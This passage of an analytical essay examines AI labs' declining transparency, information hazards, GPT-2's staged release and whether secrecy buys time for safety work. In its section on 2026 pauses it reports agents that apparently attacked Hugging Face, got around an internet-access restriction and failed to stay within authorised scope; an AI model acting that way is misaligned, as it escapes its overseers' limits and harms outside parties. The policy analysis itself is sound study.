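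Meta stopped disclosing how many processors it had used and instead gave the total processor time, 7.38 million hours on a named type of chip. Wan and colleagues count this change as a partial loss of transparency, but the total time is arguably more useful for estimating compute.

### The most secret subjects

Companies disclosed least about their training data. On average, they satisfied 15% of the indicators on properties such as its size and languages, and 31% of those on where it came from. The average for compute was 26%. Companies also disclosed little about what happens after release, satisfying an average of 25% of the indicators on how people use the models and 29% of those on the models' impact. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes the whole industry as opaque on these subjects.

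Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at most 3 points each, out of 34, for disclosing what goes into a model. They also note that the companies thought to use the most compute disclosed the least about it.

The companies' explanations are mostly commercial. For 27 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary and that it kept it private to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google was more specific, warning that details about training data could help someone plant corrupting material in it. It also said that exact figures for compute and model size, combined with other details, could reveal its approach to competitors and help "bad actors" reverse-engineer its systems. The security reasons might become stronger as models become more dangerous, but Google's stated concerns would apply to a fairly weak model too.

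Labs have also become more secretive in ways the Index mostly doesn't measure. Google DeepMind has tightened its rules on publishing research papers, for example, and several labs hide their models' raw chains of thought.

### Two releases side by side

The table shows what share of the indicators on each subject five developers satisfied for their 2025 flagship models.

| Subject | OpenAI o3 | Anthropic Claude 4 | Google Gemini 2.5 | Meta Llama 4 | IBM Granite 3.3 |
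|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources of data | 8% | 25% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Properties of data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| Compute | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 100% |
| Size, architecture and similar | 0% | 25% | 0% | 75% | 100% |
| Capabilities | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| Monitoring after release | 71% | 57% | 43% | 29% | 100% |

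OpenAI's o3 and IBM's Granite 3.3 show the clearest contrast. OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about o3's architecture and did not say which earlier model it came from. It satisfied one of the twelve indicators on data sources and none of the nine on compute, while IBM satisfied all of them. IBM described its data in enough detail for outsiders to recreate it, and gave auditors and other outside parties access to the data itself. It also released its training code and broke down the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model, which was about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pretraining run.

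The two companies are much closer on safety. When OpenAI released o3, it published risk tests, named outside evaluators and measured how well its safeguards worked. But unlike IBM, it didn't release the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. OpenAI satisfied five of the seven indicators on monitoring after release, which include rewards for finding flaws and the reporting of security incidents and misuse. A company can satisfy these indicators by having channels and policies, so a good score doesn't show how often anything has gone wrong.

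The Index leaves out nonprofits, some of which disclose more than most companies. The Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3 in November 2025 with its weights, training data, code and saved copies from different stages of training. Anyone can search the training data for a test's questions to see whether the model might have memorised the answers. OLMo 3 was not a frontier model, though, so its release doesn't show that the drawbacks of doing the same would be acceptable for a frontier lab.

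### Are the most capable models the least transparent?

The AI Index, a separate annual survey from Stanford, found in 2026 that the most advanced models were now the least transparent and that companies disclosed little about how they trained them, according to A News, citing a report by Axios. The Transparency Index shows a similar pattern. Its three highest scorers in 2025 were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, none of which makes frontier models. Writer said its flagship cost $7–8 million. Anthropic and Google had the two leading models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking of capability, in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Neither company had disclosed the training compute of its 2025 flagship.

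This pattern would appear if labs hid more as their models became more dangerous, but a purely commercial policy would also produce it, because the most capable models are the most valuable to copy. The three top scorers also sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such customers want to know what they are buying because they take on some of the model's risks.

Labs may also tell selected readers things they don't tell the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents to see what 13 organisations had published about their models' effects. It found that developers increasingly share information privately, and that voluntary commitments and recent laws are encouraging this. The public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common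 serious incidents are. The leading organisations had made moderate progress on reporting incidents and violations of their policies, while the rest had made little. A review of public documents can't show whether regulators already have the missing information.

### Meta's retreat from open weights

Meta was the best-known American advocate of open-weight models. It had the highest score in the first Transparency Index, but by 2025 its score had fallen to 31. That year it released the weights of Llama 4 without the kind of technical report that had accompanied Llama 2. In April 2026 it replaced the Llama series with Muse Spark, whose weights it kept private, but that August it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer.

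Meta had therefore become less open about its methods while still giving away its best model. Mistral's score also fell, from 55 to 18, when the Index switched from one of Mistral's open-weight models to a closed one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

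### Did safety disclosure grow as method disclosure shrank?

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expected to publish less of its research while sharing more about safety. Something like this has happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. For their 2025 models, both satisfied 60% of the indicators on risks and 80% of those on safeguards, but none on compute. Anthropic's safety documents have also grown, from about 40 pages for the Claude 3 model card in March 2024 to about 120 for the Claude 4 system card the following year. OpenAI made most of its cuts to information about methods earlier, with GPT-4, and had little left to withdraw after that. Its recent release of loss figures restored only some information about progress.

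The description does not fit other companies well. Meta disclosed far more about Llama 4's design than about its risks, and satisfied none of the indicators on safeguards. Google satisfied only 20% of the indicators on risks. Only four of the thirteen companies tested their models for risks before release and published the results at launch.

Longer documents can also omit information that shorter ones included. In GPT-4's system card, OpenAI explained how reviewers and automated systems detected misuse and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. Wan and colleagues found much less about this in o3's system card. For GPT-4, OpenAI also checked how many exam questions the model had seen in training, and admitted that it had accidentally included part of one set of test problems in the training data. In 2025, none of the thirteen companies earned the point for measuring and disclosing such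 overlap, so readers had no good way to tell how much high test scores reflected memorised answers.

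## Whether technical details help people who want to do harm

Google warned that details about compute and model size could help "bad actors". This reason for secrecy would apply even if Google had no competitors. Whether it is a good reason depends on who the bad actors are and what they could do with the details.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Its examples include specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and general ideas, such as using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes just knowing that somebody has succeeded helps. A lab that keeps its recipe private but announces that a new kind of training works may therefore have already revealed something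 useful.

Bostrom thought that drawing attention to public information could make it more dangerous, because an attacker would otherwise have to search through many possible ways of doing harm. Clumsy attempts at secrecy can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices that someone is trying to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable.

Bostrom's term "information hazard" is very broad. It covers the risk that a company loses intellectual property to a rival, so a lab could truthfully call a method an information hazard when the only harm it expects is to its own sales. Bostrom was cataloguing harms and didn't try to weigh them against the benefits of publishing.

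A lab that wants to withhold a technical detail because of misuse needs three premises:

1. The detail gives attackers something useful that they lack.
2. They couldn't soon get it some other way.
3. It helps them more than it helps the people trying to stop them.

The argument fails if any of these is false. The same amount of help can lead to worse harm as models become more capable, but a detail that attackers can't use doesn't help them, however dangerous the model is.

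### Why software flaws are a poor guide

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) identify what determines whether publishing research increases or reduces deliberate misuse. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a lab could accept their analysis and still publish something that slightly helps attackers.

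Shevlane and Dafoe argue that how much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or learning it from each other, and whether they could use it. Some attackers won't read or understand a research paper, and others will lack the equipment. Publication therefore most helps attackers who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

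Which malicious actors a release helps depends on what the lab releases. A scientific insight mostly helps experts who couldn't quite have reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, because experts could write their own after reading the paper. Weights help anyone who can't afford to train a model.

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many people will start working on a solution once they hear of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

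Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker, wait for a fix and then publish the details. This works well because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret wouldn't protect users for long.

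Flaws in locks can be hard to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. He knew of no simple and completely effective remedy other than giving up master keys, and owners around the world would have had to replace their locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the weaknesses that AI misuse exploits are often hard to fix, like flaws in physical locks, because many of them lie in how people deal with each other. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, which a software patch can't change.

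Researchers sometimes reply that publishing a model helps others build detectors for its output, but an attacker can train a system to get past a detector. Researchers who built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that the articles that slipped past their detector were harder to catch afterward, unless they retrained the detector on many of them. Even a good detector might be too expensive or intrusive to use. Catching fake voices, for example, could require a company to monitor everyone's calls.

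Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reasoned from general features of the field and didn't measure how often this happens. Their argument is weaker when the misuse is hacking, because defenders can patch the software under attack.

### The bird flu papers

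Biologists have already argued over whether to publish results without methods. In 2011, two teams made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible between ferrets, which suggested that it might also become able to spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*.

On 20 December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions of two H5N1 studies but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. The board wanted selected researchers to have the full versions, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. More than 20 of its members said in a comment quoted by The Scientist that the potential harm of full publication exceeded the benefits. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals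 to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reported that Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, said he recognised the motive but considered the full details of flu research essential for public health.

The board changed its mind in March 2012, after Kawaoka's and Fouchier's teams had revised their papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further revision. By then the board had heard more from flu specialists and seen unpublished data on the disease, according to the NIH, the US government's medical research agency. The NIH also said the findings applied directly to ongoing influenza monitoring. Scientists who know which genetic changes help the virus spread can look for them in samples from birds. On 20 April the government agreed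 to full publication, according to Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't*, and both papers came out that year.

The board weighed harm against benefit both times but reached opposite answers within four months. The answers differed largely over how useful the details were to defenders. A frontier lab's training recipe has no equally obvious defensive use, so the eventual decision to publish doesn't easily apply to AI. The six votes against Fouchier's paper also show that experts who have read everything can still disagree.

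Labs now do something similar to the board's first proposal when they publish results from tests for dangerous abilities but keep the test materials private, as OpenAI did with o3. In a test of biological knowledge, the prompts and good answers could themselves be hazardous, while the score mostly helps readers judge whether to worry. OpenAI may have had other reasons for keeping the materials private, such as the risk that later models would memorise published test questions.

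### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text that could write fairly convincing paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the trained model because of concerns about "malicious applications", and released a much smaller version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It published a paper on the method but not the training code or dataset.

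OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. Some researchers thought withholding the model was a sensible precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI did not settle on a staged release until May 2019.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. The February version had 124 million parameters, or weights. OpenAI then released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, on 5 November. Between releases, it studied possible harms with outside partners and looked for signs of misuse. OpenAI said in August that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter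 version could change that plan.

In August, before OpenAI had released the full version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University released a replica. They had no previous experience with language models and estimated that training took about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the students rebuilt the dataset by collecting web pages linked from Reddit posts with more than three upvotes. OpenAI had published little about how it cleaned its data, so the students worked out their own procedure. Their model performed about as well as OpenAI's on most of the test texts they compared.

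The students argued that withholding GPT-2 was pointless because so many people could rebuild it, and that defenders needed large models to detect generated text. Gokaslan also told Shevlane and Dafoe that the delay of several months seemed long compared with the month or so that is common before disclosing software flaws. But research on how people might misuse a model usually takes weeks, months or even years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), so a one-month delay would often be too short to learn much.

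The students' replication of GPT-2 is strong evidence against one of the premises, that attackers couldn't soon get the model another way. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had published the method, because the students had OpenAI's paper and the text encoder from its smaller models, and could reuse most of Grover's code. A criminal would have found it considerably harder to invent all this than to copy it.

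By November 2019, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" of GPT-2. People found its output convincing, and malicious users could adapt the model to their purposes, but OpenAI had found only some discussion of using it for spam and phishing. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) divides possible attackers into people with few skills or resources, groups able to build a malicious product, and well-funded organisations such as those backed by states. The last group is the most capable and probably the least likely to discuss its plans in an online forum. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

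The lack of evidence of misuse has several possible explanations. Staged release may have worked, attackers may have hidden what they did, or GPT-2 may not have been useful enough to them. OpenAI's remarks support the last explanation, because it thought misuse would become more likely as text generators became more reliable and coherent. If that explanation is right, the episode is weak evidence about more capable models. It also mainly concerns withholding weights, because OpenAI described how GPT-2 worked when it announced the model, which a frontier lab today would probably not do.

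### More dangerous than what?

GPT-2 could write spam, but people can write spam without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that researchers should measure marginal risk, which is the risk an open-weight model adds to what society already faces from closed models, web search and other existing technology.

Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. Researchers describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. They then establish how serious the risk already is and what defences exist. Next, they look for evidence that open models add to the risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. They noted that these studies weren't necessarily wrong,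 but didn't show by themselves that open models had increased the risk.

Researchers showed that open models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. But the same information was already online, and two studies found that language models did not help people find what they needed for an attack significantly better than the internet did.

Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two risks themselves. They judged that open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same tools. They found that open models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images of real people. These results date from February 2024, and the one about software flaws assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Anyone relying on that result in 2026 would need to recheck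 that assumption.

The paper is about weights, but the same question applies to technical details. The relevant comparison is between an attacker who has read a lab's description of its methods and one who has only existing research papers and open-weight models. Someone who wants to write phishing emails can already download a model that does it well, so they would gain almost nothing from learning how a lab trained a better one.

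However, the marginal risk of each paper can look small even when the combined risk of all of them is large. If twenty papers each save an attacker one month of work, every author can truthfully say that his own paper made little difference, but together they save the attacker twenty months. Shevlane and Dafoe anticipated this problem and reject the excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Kapoor and colleagues' method allows hypothetical baselines, so it can account for this combined risk if researchers compare two publication policies, but not if they only compare the world before and after a single paper.

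Neither approach settles who should have to prove their case. Kapoor and colleagues show that the evidence of added danger was weak, but this doesn't establish that the danger was small. They also admit that their method can't account for risks nobody has thought of, which a lab training a model with new abilities has good reason to worry about.

### Expensive methods and cheap ones

If a lab published a training procedure that only works on a billion-dollar computer, a lone criminal couldn't use it. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that even the Llama 2 models, which were far less demanding, would have cost around $6 million to train at early 2024 prices. The details would help rival companies, and a hostile state with enough hardware might use them to build a model for hacking or surveillance. They would help a state most if it could afford the computer but its researchers were a few steps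 behind.

It is less clear whether the details would help that state more than its victims. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A training procedure is somewhat more useful for defence, because a friendly government or company could use it to train a model that finds and fixes flaws in its own software. But only organisations with similar computers could do this, so the procedure might not much help a small country under attack.

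The price of using a published method also falls. Andrej Karpathy wrote in January 2026 that he could train a model to beat GPT-2's score on a set of tests in about three hours for $73. Training GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. He put the reduction at 600-fold, or about 2.5-fold a year (quoted in Willison, 2026). At the same rate, the billion-dollar run would cost under $2 million after seven years. Nobody knows whether the rate applies to frontier models. The method would probably be public or out of date by then anyway, but if it were still useful, the lab couldn't take back its description once an attacker could afford to use it.

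A published procedure is more worrying if it is cheap to carry out. If a lab published a way to make any open-weight model much better at hacking with one day of training on a rented computer, many criminals could use it immediately. They could run the models on their own machines, where the developer couldn't monitor them, and nobody could recall the copies.

People have already adapted open-weight image generators to make sexual pictures of particular individuals, and shared the adapted versions with others who lacked the skill to make their own. Kapoor and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to stop the original models from spreading, because many of them run on a phone or laptop. They think authorities and platforms would do better to target the adapted versions and the pictures.

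Attackers are also more likely to discover a procedure by themselves if it is cheap, because they can afford to experiment. A lab would gain nothing by hiding that additional training can remove a model's safeguards, for example, because this is well known. The argument for secrecy is strongest when a procedure is cheap to use but hard to think of.

The risk of publishing a way around a model's safeguards also depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. If the model runs only on the lab's servers, the lab can often fix the problem for every user at once, so it makes sense to follow the software security custom of telling the lab and giving it time to respond before publishing. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but attackers will keep the old one, so publishing the method may still help them after the fix.

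As frontier training becomes more expensive, fewer attackers can afford to use a description of it, even though the models are more dangerous. But as open-weight models improve, effective and cheap procedures for modifying them become more useful to criminals. A lab mainly worried about criminal misuse would therefore guard its cheap post-training techniques more closely than its model sizes or training compute. Labs do keep many of those techniques private, but they are also very secretive about compute figures, which would be almost useless to a criminal.

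## Whether keeping methods private buys time for safety work

A rival lab can use a frontier lab's training procedure right away, though a lone criminal can do little with it. Labs have a commercial reason to hide their methods from rivals, and they may also have a safety reason, because a lab with close competitors might not be able to stop and fix a dangerous system without being overtaken. If so, a method might be worth withholding even if no criminal could use it.

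Bostrom set out this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. He knew of no earlier academic work on the question and called his conclusions tentative.

### Good now, risky later

Bostrom thought openness is mostly beneficial in the short run. Algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, so publishing them lets more people use them. Over a longer period, a general rule requiring labs to publish might discourage companies from investing in research, but it would also stop researchers from duplicating each other's work. He guessed that a lab that chose to publish more would slightly speed up AI, and that faster progress would do more good than harm for some time.

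Bostrom was more worried about systems at or above human level, whose developers will have to make them do what their designers intend, which he calls the control problem. Part of the solution may depend on the details of the finished system, in which case the leading lab has to pause making its system smarter while it does the safety work. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the leader probably has several rivals close behind. Any of them could skip the safety work, like Alexander's Dr. Amoral, and the more rivals there are, the more likely one will. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system less useful. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which a lab could use only if no rival was close.

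This reason for secrecy gets stronger as models improve. Early results will have spread by the time the final stage begins, whether or not a lab publishes them, so a lab could start open and close later, as Sutskever proposed to Musk. But Bostrom noticed that a lab that can close whenever it likes hasn't really committed to sharing the benefits of AI, which people had hoped openness would ensure by stopping a small group from keeping them for itself.

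He applied the argument mainly to scientific insights and source code. He thought valuable datasets were similar, though many are useful for only one application and some contain private information. But he wanted developers to share their safety techniques, as long as this didn't reveal too much else. He also favoured openness about goals, because rivals who expect to benefit from the leader's success have less reason to race. Openness about capabilities would help society prepare but might make the race worse.

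### A six-month safety step

Suppose a lab finishes a very powerful system and needs six more months to make it safe. Its nearest rival, which would skip the safety work, is eight months behind if the lab keeps its methods private and four months behind if it publishes them. These numbers are invented.

spare time = lead − length of the safety step

If the lab keeps its methods private, it has a safe system 8 − 6 = 2 months before the rival finishes an unsafe one. Publishing them changes the margin to 4 − 6 = −2 months, so the rival finishes two months before the lab does. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects this margin.

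| Assumption | Spare months if private | Spare months if published | Does secrecy decide whether the lab finishes in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 | −2 | Yes |
| The safety step takes 3 months | 5 | 1 | No, it finishes either way |
| The safety step takes 12 months | −4 | −8 | No, it is late either way |
| Methods leak, so the private lead is only 5 months | −1 | −2 | No, it is late either way |
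| The rival lacks computing power and stays 7 months behind even with the methods | 2 | 1 | No, it finishes either way |
| Outsiders who read the methods help cut the step to 3 months | 2 | 1 | No, it finishes either way |
| The lab spends only half its lead on safety | −2 | −4 | No, it is late either way |

With the original leads, secrecy changes the outcome only if the safety step takes between four and eight months. Nobody knows in advance how long the step will take, so a longer lead still improves the lab's chances of finishing it in time. The improvement depends on how much time secrecy adds and how much of that time the lab uses for safety.

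The rival's carelessness also matters. If the rival spent six months on safety too, it would finish in month ten even with the published methods, four months after the leader. Publishing would have halved the leader's lead, but nobody would have built an unsafe system.

Even if the leader in this example finishes safely in month six, the careless rival still finishes its unsafe system in month eight. Bostrom suggests that a leader could use its remaining lead to organize enough global coordination to stop others from launching dangerous systems, but two months is not long for that. The leader might do better to share its safety technique with the rival, if the technique works on the rival's system and doesn't slow it down much.

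### Do labs spend a lead on safety?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a promise that closely follows this reasoning. Anthropic would delay development and deployment if it had, or would soon have, a "highly capable" model and had clear evidence that no competitor would soon develop one. The policy defines such a model as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead.

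Under the previous version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Another justification, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could have forced it into costly safeguards or a pause.

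A lab's promise to use a future lead for safety work is less reliable if the lab can rewrite the promise when the time comes. Anthropic could always revise its Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had easily got the impression that the old policy bound Anthropic to pause, and that the company was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

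The new promise also has a practical weakness, because Anthropic needs clear evidence that its rivals are behind, and they may have unannounced models. If every lab hides its progress as well as its methods, the condition may never clearly apply. Anthropic kept the promise in the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and stated that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

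Labs paused some of their work in 2026. After OpenAI found in July that its own agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August, after tightening its controls, and began releasing the Astra model six days later. In September, an agent got around a restriction on internet access during training, and OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer, so neither company fell as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone.

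On 30 November, Anthropic announced a different kind of pause, postponing pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security and similar problems, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Amodei said the delay could last longer than six weeks if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

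It is hard to say how much this pause cost Anthropic. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently didn't expect a six-week pause to ruin the company, but one morning's trading in a stock listed less than two weeks earlier is weak evidence of anything more. Anthropic presumably also had plenty to work with while it waited, since it had finished three unreleased models by October.

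These pauses show that labs without a long lead can still stop some of their work for weeks. Amodei described six weeks as substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Bostrom's argument therefore seems too pessimistic about short pauses, though nobody has yet tested it with a six-month one. The pauses also provide little evidence that secrecy helps. OpenAI stopped because of accidents, which would have been a good reason to stop however close its rivals were. Both companies already kept most of their methods private and still had competitors close behind. Publishing might have brought those competitors closer, but we can't tell from the pauses by how much.

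### How secrecy could make things worse

Secrecy could also shorten a lead by alarming rivals. A lab that can't see what the leader is doing may assume the leader has almost finished, and respond by spending more or testing less. If the rival in the example then finished three months sooner, the private lead would fall from eight months to five, which is too short for the safety step. The leader could try to prevent this by announcing its goals and progress while hiding its methods, although in some formal models of races, knowing more about rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous.

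The leading lab may also be careless, in which case secrecy would protect its lead and publishing would help a more careful competitor catch up. The labs don't agree about which of them are careful. OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind, whose head thought their plan to open-source AI was dangerous. Anthropic presents itself as focused on safety, but Nolan reports that in November 2026 a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

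Bostrom discusses a related excuse for secrecy, that an unusually conscientious group should keep out less conscientious contributors. He warns that most groups will think they are exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded whether or not they are, so the idea could easily become a rationalisation. He also thinks developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. A lab working in private could therefore finish its six-month safety step on time and wrongly believe it had worked.

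Finally, a lab could use its lead to get further ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that a leading company can do more to move others towards responsible practices, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Some safety researchers who have broken with the company think it has instead pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

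This possibility makes the objection more serious than it was in 2017. A lab with a powerful private model can use it to develop the next one, which may need its own safety step. The lab could use up its whole lead this way and end up with a more dangerous system without having done any more safety work. Amodei has proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next. According to Nolan, Anthropic will try a 14-day version. That would reserve some time for checks, but far less than the six months in the example.

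### Aschenbrenner's national-security version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest national-security case for secrecy in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to automate AI research within a few years and quickly lead to superintelligence, which would give the country that had it a decisive military advantage. He argued that better algorithms contributed about as much to progress as bigger computers, so a country that stole the American labs' algorithmic secrets might gain as much as it would from a computer ten or more times larger.

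Aschenbrenner thought the labs' security was so poor that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. Much like Bostrom, he argued that the United States could use part of a comfortable lead to make superintelligence safe, but that a lead of a month or two would force it to race. He wanted labs to protect themselves against spies, and declining to publish was only a small part of that.

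His deadline passed in mid-2026, and later events complicate his case. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025, it also described its training methods. Chinese developers could evidently make important advances themselves, although this doesn't show that American secrets would have been useless to them. Two months later, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if one country pursued a monopoly on superintelligence, threatened rivals would try to sabotage the project. If they are right, a large and secret lead could provoke an attack before the leader could use that lead for safety work.

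Labs also can't be confident of keeping secrets from a determined state. In explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) cited a report on protecting model weights in which the research organisation RAND found that security good enough to stop the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". Algorithmic secrets may be even harder to protect, because employees carry them in their heads. A lab that stops publishing will keep its methods from academics who might have helped with safety, but may not keep them from the rival Aschenbrenner feared most. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and plans to move more research into restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets.

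Fear of China also gives American labs a reason not to give up whatever lead they have. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He puts Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that gap, while a six-month safety step would use up at least half and possibly all of it.

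## How long a withheld method stays secret

When a lab stops publishing its methods, rivals lose only the easiest of several ways to learn them. In the hypothetical race above, secrecy kept the careless rival four months further behind. A real lab might gain four months or two weeks, depending on how fast its methods spread in other ways.

### Routes that don't need a paper

Researchers change employers and take their knowledge with them. A contract can bar an engineer from copying files, but she will remember which experiments failed, and papers rarely mention those. Some of the people who built GPT-3 left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021, so a competitor had their experience within about a year of the GPT-3 paper.

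Methods also leak when employees talk to friends at other labs or when someone steals documents. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while he secretly worked with Chinese companies. Nobody knows how common such theft is, because some cases are never discovered.

A rival can also learn from the finished model by distillation, which means collecting a large number of the model's answers and training another model to give similar ones. The rival gains some of the original model's abilities without finding out how the first lab produced them.

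Another lab can also discover a withheld method on its own. Researchers at frontier labs come from the same universities, read the same papers and run into the same problems, so two labs may find the same solution within months of each other. News that an idea has worked speeds this up, because other labs can then concentrate their computing power on it.

A lab needs different defences against theft, independent discovery and distillation. Better computer security doesn't prevent independent discovery, and hiding the training recipe doesn't prevent distillation. A lab can limit distillation only by restricting who uses the model or what they see.

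### What slowed the copying of GPT-3

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier researched in 2022, is a detailed study of how GPT-3's technology spread. Cottier examined nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts. He counted a model as a replication of GPT-3 if its developer trained the same architecture from scratch and the model came within 2% of GPT-3's performance on the same tests.

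The first successful replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022. Cottier put the delay at 23 months from GPT-3's publication. OPT-175B scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, so it only just qualified as a replication. Cottier later accepted that it was probably significantly worse overall, in which case the true delay was longer.

DeepMind dated Gopher, its model that overtook GPT-3, to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It didn't publish a paper on Gopher until a year later, so anyone who judged by publications would have thought DeepMind was 19 months behind.

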